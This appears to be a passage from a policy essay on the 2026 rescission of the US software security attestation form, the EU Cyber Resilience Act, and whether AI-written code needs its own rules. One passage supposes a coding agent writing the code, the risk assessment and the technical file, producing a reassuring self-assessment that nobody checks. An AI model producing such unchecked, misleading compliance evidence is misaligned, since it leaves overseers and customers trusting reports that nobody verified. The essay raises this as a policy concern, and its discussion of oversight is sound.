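The SSDF became part of federal purchasing rules in 2022. Before using certain outside software, agencies had to obtain a self-attestation that its producer followed secure development practices drawn from the SSDF. Producers made this attestation on a government-wide "Common Form" (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026).

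On 23 January 2026 the White House budget office ended the requirement. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, Vought (2026) rescinded both memos behind it and called the old process "unproven and burdensome". Vought also argued that the process put compliance ahead of real investment in security and neglected insecure hardware, but cited no measurements of its cost or its effect on security.

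The government had already dropped a plan to write the form into its general procurement regulation, according to *Software De-Simplified* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

Agencies still have to keep a complete inventory of their software and hardware, and each must set its own policy for checking that both are secure. An agency may continue to use the form, and its contracts may require suppliers to provide a component inventory on request. A supplier could therefore face detailed demands from one agency and few from another.

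In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Lipner disagrees that the form was especially burdensome. Lipner directs SAFECode, an industry group whose guidance NIST used in writing the SSDF. SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of the SSDF's practices. Lipner thinks a company with a mature security programme would almost certainly meet the requirements anyway. If so, the form added little work for good suppliers, but it probably didn't change much about how they worked either.

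### Rules for AI-written code

Neither regime sets separate rules for code written by AI. The CRA's requirements are "technology-neutral", and its definition of a manufacturer covers any method of development. Its article on high-risk AI systems concerns products that are themselves AI systems. Vought's memo doesn't mention AI.

Buyers can require more than the law does. US agencies can write their own terms, and the CRA lets any organisation set stricter requirements for what it buys. A hospital could require a person to review all AI-written code in a product, even though the law doesn't.

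The main argument for keeping the current law is that a stolen passport does the same harm whoever wrote the faulty code, and the manufacturer is responsible either way. Sonar's *Does the CRA apply to AI-generated code?* argues for checking every change against the same standards, regardless of its origin. A rule based on authorship would also be hard to apply. Developers and agents rewrite each other's code, so a company might not know which rule covered a given function.

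New EU product liability rules strengthen this argument. They apply to products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. Freshfields explains that a manufacturer can be liable for a defect caused by the lack of a security update that it could have supplied.

One argument for added rules is that agents can write more code than a firm has time to review. If a reviewer can properly check 300 lines an hour, a developer who writes 500 lines a week creates less than two hours of review work, while an agent that writes 15,000 lines creates 50 hours. The Act requires "effective" reviews but doesn't specify how much reviewing is enough. A regulator could argue that a firm with one part-time reviewer for that agent is already breaking the rule, but the firm would learn this only if the regulator investigated.

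Companies with something to sell often argue that there is too much code for people to review. In *Cyber Resilience Act*, Chatterjee, a marketing director at Sonar, writes that manual review can't manage the risks of AI-written code at scale and presents Sonar's scanner as a solution. In *OMB Rolled Back the Rules. Security Did Not Get Easier*, Sonatype, which sells tools for securing the software supply chain, calls for automated, continuous evidence to replace signed forms. The companies may be right that people can't read everything. But if a law required automated scans, both would probably gain customers, while many vulnerable programs would still pass.

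Kemper, a researcher at a German public administration institute, shares the worry but proposes a different solution, considering expert review necessary and warning that automated testing can become "security theatre". The Act doesn't explicitly require a person to think about the risk assessment, so an agent could write the code, the assessment and the technical file. Kemper expects the self-assessed file to attract little attention until damage occurs, which would leave liability as the main remedy.

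This is a strong objection to self-assessment, with or without AI. A careless person can also write a misleadingly reassuring file, and customers of Delve allegedly received much of their evidence ready-made. AI makes such a file easier to produce and perhaps harder to recognise. A rule on independent checking would therefore make more sense if it covered all self-assessed products, whether or not their manufacturers used AI to write them.

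Sending every product to an outside assessor would be expensive, and outsiders can be lenient too, as the card-payment scanners were. It would be cheaper for authorities to pick some self-assessed products each year, read their files and hire testers to attack the products. The manufacturers wouldn't choose or pay the testers, so the testers wouldn't lose business by reporting a failure. Authorities can already demand the files and investigate products, so they would mainly need money and staff.
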